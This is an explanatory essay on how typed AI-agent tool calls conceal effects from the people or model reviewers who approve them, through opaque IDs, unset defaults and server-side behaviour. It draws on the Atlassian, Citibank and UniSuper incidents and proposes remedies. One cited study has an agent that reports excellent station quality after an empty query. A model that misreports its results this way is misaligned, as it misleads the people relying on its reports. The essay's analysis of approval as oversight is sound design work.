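# Why typed tool calls can hide harmful effects from the people who approve them

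## What an approver sees in a typed tool call

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can take actions, such as querying a database, sending an email, or deleting a server. The model usually requests an action through a tool call. Developers give it a list of tools, each with a name and fields to fill in, and the model names one tool and supplies values for its fields. Many products then pause and show the request to an approver, a person or sometimes a second model, who allows or refuses it.

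A typed tool call names one tool and gives arguments that must fit a declared schema. The schema is a machine-readable list of the tool's fields, their types (text, number, true or false) and which ones are required. Software can quickly and reliably check that a call fits the schema, but a call that passes can still give the approver very little idea of what will happen when it runs.

### How a request reaches the approver

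Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes an arrangement in which the model emits a structured request, another program carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. When a developer has defined the tool, the model sees the schema and the result but not the code that runs in between. The person approving the request doesn't see that code either.

The requests are usually in JSON, a text format for data. A JSON object is a set of names and values in curly brackets, such as `{"location": "New York"}`. Each value can be text (a "string"), a number, true, false, null, a list or another object. JSON defines only how the data are written, so sender and receiver have to agree separately on what they mean, according to *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, a standard from TC39, the committee that maintains JavaScript.

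A schema adds rules about the call's structure, such as requiring the field `location` to be present and to hold a string. JSON Schema's *What is a schema?*, the introduction to the most common language for writing schemas, explains that a schema can't capture some relationships between pieces of data, so a complex format will probably need a second round of checks, written in ordinary code, on what the data means. A call that passes the schema's checks is well-formed, but it may still have an effect that nobody wants.

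Under the Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting models to tools, a server is the program that offers the tools. It publishes a definition for each tool: a name, a plain-language description, a schema, and possibly annotations, which are optional labels such as "read-only". The client, the application the person is using, fetches these definitions and passes them to the model. In the weather tool example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the model fills in "New York", the client sends the server the tool's name and that one argument, and the server returns 72°F and partly cloudy.

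A tool call can be checked at several points. Strict mode, which OpenAI's *Function calling* recommends leaving on, makes the model's output fit the schema. The client can check the arguments before sending them, and the protocol requires the server to validate what it receives.

The approval prompt appears after the model has written its request and before the client sends it. The Model Context Protocol recommends this prompt but doesn't require it, and also recommends that clients show the user the tool's inputs. Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* tells approvers to review the tool name and input parameters, then approve a single use or something broader. *Use tools with agents* tells users to expand the tool details to see the inputs. Most confirmations are read-only, so an approver who spots a wrong value has to reject the call and tell the agent what to change.

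Similarly, ChatGPT's developer mode asks for confirmation by default before any action that writes data, and the user has to click a small arrow to see the full JSON. The user can also have it remember an approval for the rest of the conversation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* warns that a wrong write action can destroy, alter or share data, so it asks users to review the input carefully.

Some coding tools can have a model review calls in place of a person. Visual Studio Code has a setting in which a language model assesses each call and passes on to the user only those it does not approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which a classifier reviews actions. Such a reviewer can read faster than a person and does not get bored, but unless someone gives it more information, it has only the same tool name and arguments to judge by.

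### Why developers type their calls

The alternative to typed tools is to give the agent a command line where it can write any command, which is hard to restrict with rules. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a rule meant to limit the download program `curl` to GitHub addresses. The rule misses the same request if an option comes before the address, if the address begins with https instead of http, if a short link redirects to GitHub, or if the command keeps the address in a variable. Anthropic calls such patterns "fragile". It suggests blocking `curl` and similar programs and giving the agent a typed fetching tool, so that a rule can check the address against a list of permitted domains. This works only if the command line is closed off as well, since an agent that still has it can reach the network some other way. Microsoft likewise calls Visual Studio Code's command matching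 "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

Typed tools avoid much of this trouble. The list of actions is fixed, and the arguments are in labelled fields that a program can read without guessing. An administrator can therefore set rules for each tool, so that an agent may read a calendar freely, must ask before adding an event and can never delete one. Good schemas also rule out some nonsensical calls. OpenAI gives the example of a light switch with separate true-or-false fields for "on" and "off", which allows a call to set both to true. Using a single field prevents this. The problems described below are not a reason to go back to free text.

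A typed call doesn't show the text of the procedure it runs. Suppose a script goes through a folder, shares each file with the whole company and emails everybody about it. An approver can read the loop, the line that shares the file and the line that sends the mail, though this may be tedious. The equivalent typed call shows only a name and a couple of values, and the loop is on the server. The difference is one of degree, since scripts also call other programs, and a one-line script can hide as much as any tool.

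### An invented example

Suppose that a company's document service offers a tool named `share_document`. (The company, the tool and the numbers here are all invented.) Its schema has four fields. `file_id` is a required string, and `role` is required and must be "reader", "commenter" or "editor". `audience` and `notify` are optional. An employee asks an agent to let colleagues see the menu for the office party. The agent searches the document store, takes an ID from the results and issues this call:

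```json
{
  "name": "share_document",
  "arguments": {
    "file_id": "1kQz7VbN0xTfE3mR",
    "role": "reader"
  }
}
```

The call is well-formed because the ID is a string, "reader" is an allowed value, and the two missing fields are optional. The approval prompt shows the tool's name, the ID and the word "reader", with buttons to allow or deny the call. "Reader" looks like the cautious choice, so the employee clicks allow.

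The server now looks up the ID, which the agent had taken from the wrong line of the search results. It belongs to a folder called "Salary review", and sharing the folder shares all 340 documents inside it. The call named no audience, so the server uses its default, everyone in the company. The call also left out `notify`, which defaults to true, so 2,000 people receive an email with a link. The employee had read everything on the screen, and all of it was accurate.

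Most of this example has a counterpart in Google Drive, but the company-wide default audience is made up. In the request that shares a file, described in Google's *Method: permissions.create*, `fileId` can hold the ID of a single file or of an entire shared drive. If the request shares with users or groups and leaves out `sendNotificationEmail`, Drive still sends the notification email. Google also documents that a folder's permissions pass down to all the files and folders inside it.

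### What the call leaves out

The situation fits in one line:

**effect = S(tool name, given arguments, defaults, current state)**

S is the server's code. The defaults are the values the server uses for fields the call left out, and the current state is what the server holds at that moment, such as which document has which ID, what is in the folder and who works at the company. The approver sees the tool name and the given arguments, but not the defaults, the current state or S.

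An approver can judge a call from its name and arguments alone only if its effect would be acceptable under any defaults and any plausible system state. A weather lookup mostly meets this condition because it changes little whatever the server does, but `share_document` does not.

Stricter type checking does not help. Suppose the menu's ID is `1kQz7VbN0xTfE3mT`, one character away from the folder's. The two calls have the same tool, fields and types, so a validator that checks only the call against the schema must give both the same verdict, even though one shares a menu and the other exposes the payroll. A schema can list permitted values, as this one does for `role`, but a list of permitted documents would need updating whenever somebody created a file. Such a list also couldn't determine whether a call is safe, because the company does want to share the salary folder with some people.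 The same call can even have different effects on different days. If a colleague moves a confidential file into a folder on Monday night, sharing that folder on Tuesday exposes a file that wasn't there on Monday afternoon.

The agent has probably said in the conversation that it is about to share the party menu, but an approver can't rely on that to catch a wrong ID. The same model picked the ID, and if it is mistaken about what the ID refers to, its description will contain the same mistake. With a shell command, the approver can compare the description with the command itself. The sample prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows the description "Run the test suite" together with the command `npm test`, and a programmer can see that the two agree, but nobody can see whether "party menu" agrees with `1kQz7VbN0xTfE3mR`.

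The missing information has four sources: identifiers, defaults, payloads and server-side semantics. A single call can involve several of them, as the invented example does.

An opaque identifier is a value, such as a random string, that points to a resource without describing it. Developers often choose opaque identifiers on purpose. Under the Model Context Protocol guidance, a server that has to keep track of something between calls, such as a shopping cart, gives the model an identifier like `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model passes it back later. The guidance favours opaque identifiers because readable ones are easier to guess. This is sensible protection against outsiders, but it also means an approver can't tell from the identifier which resource the call will affect.

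Silent defaults are values that a server uses for omitted fields, so the call does not show them. A schema can declare a default, but JSON Schema's *Annotations* explains that validation does not fill it in; a missing value typically means the same as the default. Automated rules can miss these defaults too. In Claude Code, a rule about a parameter never matches a call that omits it, even if the rule covers every possible value. OpenAI's strict mode partly solves the problem, perhaps by accident, because it requires every field and uses null for those the model leaves unset. With strict mode, the prompt in the example would have included `audience: null`, which would not have told the employee who the audience was but would have given them a reason to ask.

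Payloads, the data that a call carries in its arguments, pose a different problem because the approver may have everything on the screen and still be unable to read it. A payload can run to thousands of lines. It can also be encoded, since JSON does not suit binary data and developers commonly convert such data into long strings of letters and digits. When a shell command exceeds 10,000 characters, Claude Code's analysis cannot parse it, so a person is always asked to approve it.

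Server-side semantics means what the receiving system does when it runs the call, including effects that aren't clear from the tool's name. Some of this hiding results from good engineering advice. OpenAI suggests merging functions that always run one after the other, so that a tool for querying a location would also mark it. It also suggests that developers leave out arguments their application already knows. A refund tool then becomes `submit_refund()`, with no parameters, and the application's own code supplies the order number. This gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake, but anyone approving the call can't see which order is being refunded.

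Designers can also make an effect visible in the call. When a Google Drive request transfers ownership of a file, the current owner becomes a writer, and Google requires the caller to set a field named `transferOwnership` "as an acknowledgement of the side effect". An approver who reads that call will learn that ownership is changing, but not what happens to the previous owner or which file is involved.

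## Identifiers that passed review: the Atlassian deletions of 2022

On 5 April 2022 Atlassian, the Australian company that makes the project tracker Jira and the document tool Confluence, accidentally deleted 883 customer sites. No AI was involved. Engineers ran a script that listed what to delete by ID, and their colleagues had reviewed it beforehand. The reviewers were in much the same position as the employee who approved `share_document`. They had the IDs in the script but didn't look up what they pointed to.

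### How a script for removing an app deleted whole sites

Atlassian (2022) explained the accident in a post-incident review. In 2021, it had built an acquired app called Insight into one of its own products, and it now wanted to remove the old standalone version from the sites that still had it. One team requested the removal and another carried it out with an existing script. The script needed the ID of each installed app, but for most of the sites, the requesting team supplied the ID of the site itself, which contains all the Atlassian products a customer uses there. It's an easy mistake to make, since a list of sites is a reasonable answer when someone asks where to remove an app.

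The script sent its requests to an API, an interface through which programs give a system instructions. This API accepted both kinds of ID and deleted whatever the ID named, without any warning about which kind it had received. In an invented notation, two of the requests might have looked like this:

```text
delete(id = "8f2c61d0")    removes the Insight app from one site
delete(id = "b47e09a3")    removes a site and every product on it
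```

The script ran from 07:38 to 08:01 UTC, deleting 883 sites one at a time. The sites belonged to 775 customers, the first of whom complained at 07:46, fifteen minutes before the script finished. Atlassian didn't connect the complaint with the script until 08:53.

Some customers waited 14 days to get their sites back. Atlassian had backups, and by its account no customer lost more than five minutes of data. But it had no automated way to restore hundreds of sites at once, and its data stores also held the data of unaffected customers, so engineers couldn't return everything to an earlier state. At first they created a new site, with new IDs, for each deleted one. Other systems had stored the old IDs, so the engineers had to update those records. This process had about 70 steps and would have taken three weeks to restore all customers. A second method reused the old IDs, which removed more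 than half of the steps.

The script had also deleted customers' contact details. Atlassian's support form required a valid site address, so most of the affected customers couldn't use it to report that their site was gone.

### Why the checks missed it

Atlassian's standard peer review looked at "which endpoint was being called and how". (An endpoint is the address at which an API accepts a particular kind of request.) The script called the right endpoint in the right way, but a reviewer could have told whether an ID belonged to an app or a site only by looking it up in Atlassian's data.

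Engineers also tested the script in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. The customers' IDs did not exist there, so the test couldn't show what the script would delete in production. In terms of the formula above, staging could reproduce the server's code but not its current state.

The first run in production, the live system, used 30 correct app IDs that the engineers had obtained before the miscommunication. It removed the app from those 30 sites and did no harm, which must have looked like much better evidence, but it did not test the list that came next. A trial on one entry from that second list would have deleted one customer's site, and presumably somebody would then have stopped.

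Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script deleted the sites through a standard workflow. Deleting a site is a normal operation on a customer account, and the software treated each of these deletions as valid.

The script may also have run in the wrong mode. It could either mark sites for deletion, which left them recoverable, or delete them permanently. According to iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*, the company's chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath, first wrote that the script ran with "the wrong execution mode and the wrong list of IDs". The later review doesn't mention the mode, so it is hard to know how much the mode mattered.

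Viswanath also called the script "faulty". In a forum thread opened by Atlassian's head of engineering, Stephen Deasy (2022), one affected customer disagreed, arguing that the script had done exactly what people told it to do and that nobody had verified the action before it ran in production. This seems right, since Atlassian did check the script but the error was in the list.

### One field for two kinds of resource

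To a programmer this looks like a type error, which declared types are supposed to prevent. The API accepted either an app's ID or a site's ID, although a site contains apps. When a site's ID was given by mistake, the call deleted everything the customer had on the site instead of only the retired app.

A similar mistake at Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, took down its R2 storage service for 59 minutes. An employee was handling a report of a phishing site and, according to a company statement quoted by SC Media, disabled the service's gateway instead of the one endpoint or storage bucket in the report.

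AI agents also confuse different kinds of ID. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) lists "identifier confusion" among the ways agents fail when querying company databases. A billing account number, a contract number and a service identifier can all relate to the same customer, but a query that needs one of them won't work properly with another.

Three changes to the interface might have prevented Atlassian's error. They are less effective when the ID belongs to an app, but the wrong customer's app.

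| Repair | A site's ID instead of an app's | The ID of another customer's app |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fields, `app_id` and `site_id` | The server finds no such app and refuses | The server deletes the wrong app |
| Prefixed IDs, `app_...` and `site_...` | A reader can see the error, and a program can reject it | The ID looks correct |
| Resolved name and kind shown before approval | A reader can see the error | A reader can see the error if they know which customer was meant |

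Separate fields for app and site IDs would probably have stopped the script even if nobody had noticed the mistake. The schema would have accepted a site ID in `app_id`, since both IDs are text, but the server would have searched for it only among apps, found nothing and returned an error. This works as long as apps and sites never share an ID. If a company numbered both from 1 upwards, a script given the ID of site 42 would delete app 42, which might be unrelated. Long random IDs make such a match extremely unlikely.

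An agent may continue past the error, though. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a test of agents on office workflows, describes a model that searched for an existing incident report using an identifier in the wrong format. It found nothing and created a new report.

Somebody can also choose the wrong operation. Microsoft's Azure cloud has one call for deleting a database and another for deleting the server that hosts it. In May 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft Azure outage in Brazil caused by typo*, an update to a clean-up job replaced the first call with the second. The job deleted a server along with 17 production databases, and the outage lasted more than ten hours. Reviewers could have seen the change, but it was hidden in a large batch of routine edits. An internal run had caused no trouble because the bug took effect only when the job found a database copy old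 enough to delete. The job found one in the customer environment.

**Prefixes** put the kind of resource into the ID. The payments company Stripe has used them since 2012, so a customer's ID starts with `cus_` and an account's with `acct_`. *Choosing your ID type*, by Stripe's Paul Asjes, shows broken code in which the error is obvious because a `cus_` ID sits where an account ID belongs. With prefixes, Atlassian's script for deleting apps would have contained hundreds of IDs starting with `site_`. Reviewers might still have missed them while concentrating on the code, so it would be safer to have software check as well. JSON Schema lets a developer require text to match a pattern, and a field that only accepts values starting with `app_` rejects a site's ID before an approver sees the call.

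Without such a rule, a prefix only describes the ID. Stripe has a field that accepts three kinds of payment ID to support older software, and its server uses the prefix to decide where to look. A deletion API built the same way would have recognised `site_` and deleted the site. Asjes considers adding a separate "type" value to the request but rejects it because it complicates the request and adds no information. That is reasonable for payments, but repeating the type would be useful for a deletion, because the caller would have to declare "app" and the server could refuse if the ID belonged to a site.

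Prefixes can also distinguish test data from live data. Preczn, a service that handles merchant accounts, starts live merchants' IDs with `mid_` and test merchants' IDs with `mid_test_`, according to its documentation page *Object ID prefixes*. It still accepts some older IDs with no prefix, so a rule that relies on prefixes has to handle those too.

**Resolved names** require the server to look up each ID before the deletion and show the approver what it found. In Atlassian's case, the type of object would have mattered more than its name. A reviewer who expected to remove an app from a customer called Acme would not be surprised to see "Acme" on the list, but would be unlikely to mistake "Site: Acme, including Jira and Confluence" for an app. Few people would read 883 such lines carefully, so the screen should probably start with the count "883 sites, 0 apps".

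Looking up an ID also shows whether it exists. In *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), an agent analysing a factory asked for failures at station `BOND-1`, although the bonding station's ID was `S4`. The query returned nothing, and the agent reported that quality at the station was excellent. In a later experiment with 72 tool calls whose parameters accepted any text, the model made up 43% of the identifier values.

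### The wrong ID of the right kind

Checking what kind of ID a call contains doesn't stop an agent from emailing the wrong Alex. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, tested five models on 60 simulated office tasks, such as sending an email or rescheduling a meeting. The models always chose the right tool, but when they had to act without asking questions, they chose the wrong target in 24 to 26% of runs. The tasks were deliberately confusing, so the rate in ordinary work may be much lower. The Railway deletion of 2026, described below, involved a similar problem with a bare ID for a storage volume.

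Giving the models a list of candidate targets did not help, as the error rate was still 26%. A list of people called Alex mainly helps someone who knows which one was meant, usually the user. The researchers also tried a rule that let the model act only when one candidate was clearly more likely than the others. This eliminated wrong-target actions but reduced the share of tasks completed from 74% to about 32%. That is a large drop for tasks like reading a document, but it may be acceptable for deleting one.

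Names can also give the approver too little information. In one of the deletion tasks there were several old launch plans, and the models picked one of them. An approver who saw only the words "old launch plan" would have no reason to object. They would need a detail that distinguishes the documents, such as a date or an owner.

### Readable calls and reversible calls

Atlassian's published fixes mostly make deletions easier to undo. It immediately blocked bulk deletion of sites and promised to introduce "soft deletes", which can be undone for a set period, across all its systems. In August 2022 it reported that it had reduced the number of services able to delete sites. In November it described a planned feature that would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it, so that the site's administrators could ask for it back. The announced changes do not include separate fields for apps and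 sites or a display of what each ID refers to, although Atlassian may have made such changes without announcing them.

A readable call lets the approver refuse before anything happens, while a reversible call can be just as obscure as before but makes a mistake less harmful. If the 14-day delay had existed in April 2022, the same script with the same list could still have locked out 775 customers, because users can't open a suspended site. Atlassian would then have had to lift the suspensions, which should be far quicker than rebuilding the sites. The delay only helps if somebody notices the mistake within 14 days. A customer noticed within eight minutes in 2022, but an archive that people open once a year could easily be permanently deleted before anyone noticed.

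The safe option also has to be hard to bypass. If Viswanath's first account is right, the script already had a recoverable mode, but the engineers didn't use it. Atlassian's *Reset and delete all data from your cloud site* says that customers can restore a deleted product within 14 days unless they used the immediate deletion process. Some customers want immediate deletion. Atlassian's *Ability to Self-Serve Expedited Delete of Non-Enterprise Cloud Sites*, a request in the company's public issue tracker, complains that a site can remain suspended, or even fully accessible, after its owner cancels and deletes it.

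Some safeguards limit the damage without making a call readable or reversible. After the Azure outage, Microsoft promised to lock key resources against accidental deletion, according to TechRadar's *Major Microsoft Azure outage was caused by a simple typo*. Atlassian promised to try new deletion operations on its own sites first and then move gradually through its customers. The 2022 script had already passed a trial on 30 sites, so a gradual rollout would help only if its early batches came from the same list as the later ones.

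Many actions have no reversible version. Atlassian could restore a deleted site, but a company that has emailed its salary list to the staff can't undo the disclosure, and a bank that has paid the wrong people has to ask for the money back.

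## Fields left unset: Citibank's 2020 payment and Google Cloud's 2024 deletion

On 11 August 2020 Citibank mistakenly sent nearly $900 million to a group of lenders, and the next day it asked them to return it. The lenders were owed the money on a real loan, but the loan wasn't due for another three years. Citibank made the payment because staff had left two fields unset on a form. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted part of a pension fund's computer systems because of one blank field. Neither accident involved an AI agent, but both began with a request much like a tool call. The people responsible could see the values they had entered, but not the values the software used for the fields left unset.

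### The Revlon payment

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. According to *Citibank v. Brigade* (2d Cir. 2022), a federal appeals court ruling, a few lenders were exchanging their share of this loan for a share of a newer one. Revlon owed those lenders interest up to the day of the exchange, and for convenience it decided to pay the other lenders interest too. Citibank's staff therefore had to send out the interest but keep the principal, the roughly $894 million that Revlon still owed, inside the bank.

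The easiest and perhaps only way to do this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. Staff would then direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal account for bookkeeping entries that move no money out of the bank. Most Flexcube payments went to outside parties, so the software sent money out unless the user told it not to.

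Judge Jesse Furman described the form in his 2021 opinion in the lawsuit that followed. Citibank's manual told staff to enter the wash account in three fields, PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND, but they entered it only in PRINCIPAL.

| Field | What the manual required | What staff entered |
|---|---|---|
| PRINCIPAL | Wash account | Wash account |
| FRONT | Wash account | Nothing |
| FUND | Wash account | Nothing |
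| Where the principal went | Wash account | The lenders |

Because two of the fields were unset, Flexcube followed its default and wired the principal to the lenders along with the interest. The field names probably contributed to the mistake, since someone who wants to redirect the principal and finds a field called PRINCIPAL will naturally fill in only that one.

Citibank required three people to handle such a payment. Santhosh Kuppusamy Ravi entered it and his manager, Arokia Raj, checked it. Both worked in India for a contractor, Wipro. Vincent Fratta, a Citibank senior manager in Delaware, gave the final approval. Furman found that all three believed the PRINCIPAL field was enough to keep the money in the bank. When Raj asked for approval, he noted that the principal was set to the wash account. Fratta replied that it looked good and that the principal was going there.

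They had some reason to think so. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reproduced the Flexcube screen in an article about the case and remarked that the user had clearly directed the principal to an internal account. The screen at least had fields for the two missing values, whereas a prompt that prints only a tool call's arguments doesn't show that there were other fields to fill in.

Before Raj released the payment, Flexcube also displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, with a prompt to continue. The warning didn't include the amount. Raj expected the interest to leave the bank, so he clicked yes. He would have seen the same warning if he had filled in the form correctly, so he couldn't use it to tell the payment he intended from the one he had entered.

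The three reviewers shared a single wrong belief about the form, so the second and third reviews added almost nothing. If each reviewer had independently missed one error in ten, only one error in a thousand would have gotten past all three. A fourth reviewer would have helped only if they knew the form better.

Lenders holding about $500 million of the money refused to return it. Revlon looked insolvent and its loans were trading at 20 to 30% of face value, so the lenders had little reason to give the money back. In February 2021 Furman ruled that they could keep it, under a New York rule that sometimes protects creditors who are paid a debt by mistake. In September 2022 the Second Circuit vacated that judgment because the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment.

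### The UniSuper deletion

Citibank discovered its mistake within a day, but at Google Cloud a year passed before the blank field caused damage. The customer was UniSuper, an Australian pension fund that ran some of its systems on private clouds, which are groups of servers that Google sets aside for one customer.

According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), its staff used an internal tool to set up one of these private clouds in early 2023 to meet UniSuper's particular capacity needs. They followed the company's control procedures but left one parameter blank. The system defaulted to a fixed one-year term, after which it would automatically delete the private cloud. Google describes this default as "then unknown".

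The private cloud then worked normally for a year, so a test on the first day or six months later would have found nothing wrong. Google stopped using the internal tool in the last quarter of 2023 and automated the work, but the system had already assigned the one-year term, and the deletion went ahead. Because nobody had to approve the deletion, the only people who could have caught the mistake at the approval stage were those who set up the private cloud in 2023, and they were approving its creation.

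UniSuper received no warning either. Google notifies customers before a deletion they have requested, but the blank parameter caused this one, so the system sent no notice. Customers who haven't requested a deletion seem to need the notice more, since they don't already know about it. If Google had sent notice before every deletion, whatever triggered it, UniSuper could have objected in time.

Both companies worked around the clock for several days to recover from the deletion. UniSuper's backups in Google's storage service were in the same region but were unaffected, and they helped the engineers restore the data, as did another company's backup software. iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* (2024) quotes UniSuper's chief executive as saying that services would start to return on 9 May, at first with account balances from 29 April.

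The first explanations were vaguer. A joint statement published by UniSuper (2024) on 8 May blamed a misconfiguration when Google set up the service, and iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* reports that the companies had also mentioned a previously unknown software bug. Whether an undocumented default counts as a bug is partly a matter of judgment. Citibank's staff could have looked in the manual, but a colleague checking the Google operators' work would have had to know what leaving the field blank would do, and by Google's account that rule was unknown at the time.

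Google has since corrected the behaviour that scheduled such deletions and checked its other private clouds by hand for the same problem.

An AI agent could easily cause harm after a similar delay. It might set up a server, a subscription or a regular data export, any of which can have a default end date or renewal rule that the call doesn't mention. The approver would see a harmless-looking request to create something, and the default would take effect long after the conversation in which they approved it had ended.

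### What happens to a missing field

In JSON Schema, a field is optional unless its name appears in a list called `required`. The developer can also give the field a default. Dusseault (2026), in *JSON Schema*, a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, has an example for a product sold only in packs of six, which looks like this with its outer layer removed:

```json
{
  "properties": {
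    "productName": { "type": "string" },
    "quantity": { "type": "integer", "multipleOf": 6, "default": 6 }
  },
  "required": ["productName"]
}
```

Suppose an agent sends the order `{"productName": "Sparkling water"}`. The validator accepts it because it includes a product name and the name is text. Validation doesn't fill in defaults, so the server receives an order without a quantity, and the server's code sets one. If a programmer has changed that code to send 12 bottles but forgotten to update the schema, the order still passes every check and 12 bottles arrive.

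The `default` keyword is therefore only documentation. JSON Schema (2020) allows a default to have any value, and recommends but doesn't require that it obey the rules for its own field. Test data in the Go programming language's Model Context Protocol code includes a default that breaks its field's rules. The field must hold at least four characters and its default is the three-character "bad", but an empty request still counts as valid.

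Some software does fill in defaults. jsonschema's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the help page for a Python validator, warns that a bad default could make a request pass the first check and fail the second. It still calls the feature useful and includes code for developers who want it.

Validators can also report descriptive information, such as a field's title, which an approval screen could display. They can't report the defaults for missing fields, because they can attach information only to fields that are present. For example, a validator can report that the default quantity is 6 if an order includes a quantity, but not if the order omits it, which is the only time the default matters. To show the approver the missing values, a developer has to think to add a few lines of code that compare the call with the schema and find the omitted fields.

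The keyword `default` has a firmer meaning in OpenAPI, a format for describing web APIs. Microsoft's *OpenApiSchema.Default Property* defines it as the value that the receiver will assume if the caller gives none, and says it must match the field's type. The server can still do something else if its code doesn't match its description.

A field can be left blank by omitting it, setting it to null, or setting it to an empty string. One server might use the default in all three cases, while another might clear the existing setting when it receives an empty value. The schema can forbid some of these forms, but it doesn't control how the server handles the ones it allows.

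### What a refund leaves unsaid

Stripe has an API for refunds, and the npm page for its agent software lists creating a refund among the available tools. These two sets of arguments are adapted from examples in its documentation:

```json
{ "payment_intent": "pi_Aabcxyz01aDfoo", "amount": 1000 }
{ "payment_intent": "pi_Aabcxyz01aDfoo" }
```

If the payment was in dollars, the first request refunds $10.00, because Stripe specifies dollar amounts in cents. The second refunds the entire payment, whether that was $12 or $12,000. An approver glancing at the two might well think the shorter one refunds less.

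The entry for `amount` in Stripe's technical reference, *Create a refund*, says that the field is optional and sets an upper limit, but not what happens when the caller omits it. Stripe's guide *Refund and cancel payments* is clearer. It presents the call without an amount as the ordinary refund and adds an amount for a partial one. A tool definition based only on the reference entry could easily leave out the effect of omitting the amount, which is the most important fact about the field.

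Other payment services treat a missing amount differently. Suppose a customer paid $100 and has already been refunded $30. Under Wix's *Create Refund*, a refund request without an amount is for the full $100 and fails because only $70 remains. Under VonPay's *Refunds*, the same request refunds the remaining $70. Slash's *Refunds* requires an amount. An approver who has learned one service's rule could misread a request to another.

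VonPay's rule also shows why a schema can't declare every default. When the call arrives, the server subtracts earlier refunds from the amount collected, so no fixed number would be correct for every payment. A schema can only describe the calculation in words.

A missing field can also decide who pays for a refund. On some marketplaces, the platform takes the customer's payment through Stripe and transfers the money to the seller. If the customer later gets a refund, Stripe takes the money from the platform, which has to reverse the transfer to recover it from the seller. The refund call has an optional true-or-false field for this, `reverse_transfer`. If an agent leaves it out, the approval prompt contains nothing about the seller. The customer still gets the refund, but the platform pays for it and the seller keeps the money.

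Another VonPay default can make a company pay a refund twice. Programs often repeat a request that times out, even though the server may have carried it out. To prevent duplicates, a caller can attach an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeat. VonPay warns that without a key, every repeat creates a new refund and pays the cardholder again. The key travels in a header, a part of the web request separate from the refund's own fields, so a list of those fields would not include it. Someone who approves a refund from that list can't tell whether a repeated request could cause a second payment.

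Some values that matter have no field in the request. Stripe emails the customer about a refund only if the account owner has switched on that option and the customer's record has an email address. Even if an agent filled in every field, the approver wouldn't know whether the customer would get an email.

### Requiring the field

The simplest remedy is to make the important fields required, as Slash does with the amount. A call that omits one then fails the schema check before anybody has to approve it. If Google's tool had required a term, somebody who saw "12 months" entered for a pension fund's main systems might have asked what would happen when the term ended.

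Making the fields compulsory would have helped Citibank less. Staff would have noticed FRONT and FUND, and might have opened the manual, but the form still wouldn't have shown them what to enter. A single field for the principal's destination, with the choices "lenders" and "keep inside the bank", would have been better than three compulsory fields with obscure names.

Requiring `amount` could also lead an AI agent to invent a value. A person who doesn't know what to enter can ask a colleague, but a model may make something up, as the one in the factory experiment above did. Requiring the field is still an improvement if a person reviews the call, because a wrong number on the screen is easier to question than a missing one. If nobody reviews it, a made-up value could be worse than a sensible default.

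### Choosing a safer default

Developers usually choose the default that suits most callers. Flexcube sent money out of the bank by default because most of its users wanted that. This saves effort, but it doesn't account for how much harm a mistake can do.

Suppose that one payment in 1,000 should stay inside the bank, that staff forget the destination field equally often for every kind of payment, and that wrongly holding a payment costs $100 in staff time. (These numbers are invented.) "Send" is then the cheaper default only if

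**0.001 × cost of wrongly sending < 0.999 × $100**

which means that wrongly sending a payment has to cost less than $99,900 on average. For small payments it probably does. For a loan of several hundred million dollars, "hold" is clearly better, even though it would be the wrong choice 999 times in 1,000.

This calculation doesn't account for habit. If staff have to change "hold" to "send" for nearly every payment, they will soon do it without thinking, even when they shouldn't. A narrower rule might work better. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough money for the interest, so the principal came out of the bank's own funds. Software that held any payment larger than the amount received from the borrower would have stopped this one and let most ordinary payments through.

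The safe default isn't always obvious. UniSuper needed a private cloud with no end date, but a password or a public link to a confidential file is usually safer if it expires. A test server that runs forever does little harm beyond its cost. If a refund request leaves out the amount, the safest response is probably to refuse it, since a full refund is hard to take back and a refund of zero is useless.

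Changing an existing default can also cause accidents. Some programs that leave out the amount and rely on getting a full refund would break if Stripe began to require an amount. Stripe could instead require it only in the version of the tool it offers to agents.

### Printing the defaults

The third remedy changes the prompt instead of the API. For each important field the call omits, the prompt shows the value the server will use and marks it as a default. The UniSuper request would have included a line such as "Term: 1 year, then automatic deletion (default)".

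If the application copies default values from the schema, it may print one that the server no longer uses. That is arguably worse than printing nothing, because the approver will believe it. Asking the server is more reliable, and it is the only way to get a number for a default like VonPay's remaining balance. It might also have worked for Google, because the software that applied the one-year term had the value even though the people didn't know about it.

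A more robust method is to write the value into the call before the approver sees it. In the VonPay example, the application would look up the balance, put $70 in the amount field and show the completed request, so that the approver and the server have the same number. If a colleague refunded another $20 while the request was waiting for approval, a call without an amount would refund the remaining $50, which nobody had approved. A call for $70 would return an error if the service rejects refunds larger than the remaining balance, as Stripe does, and somebody could then review the request again.

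Writing the default values into the call also protects against outdated schemas. If the schema for the bottled water gives a default of 6 but the server now uses 12, an application that writes 6 into the order gets six bottles, and the approver has seen that number. This doesn't help with account settings such as Stripe's customer emails, which the call has no field for.

### Will anybody read it?

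A reasonable objection is that all this makes prompts longer, and people don't read long prompts. Stripe's refund request has 12 parameters, all marked optional, although the caller must identify the payment somehow. One is an email address needed only for certain payment methods, such as Konbini in Japan. Another holds notes for the company's own records. A prompt that listed all 12 for a $10 refund would make the amount hard to spot, and most approvers would click "allow" out of habit.

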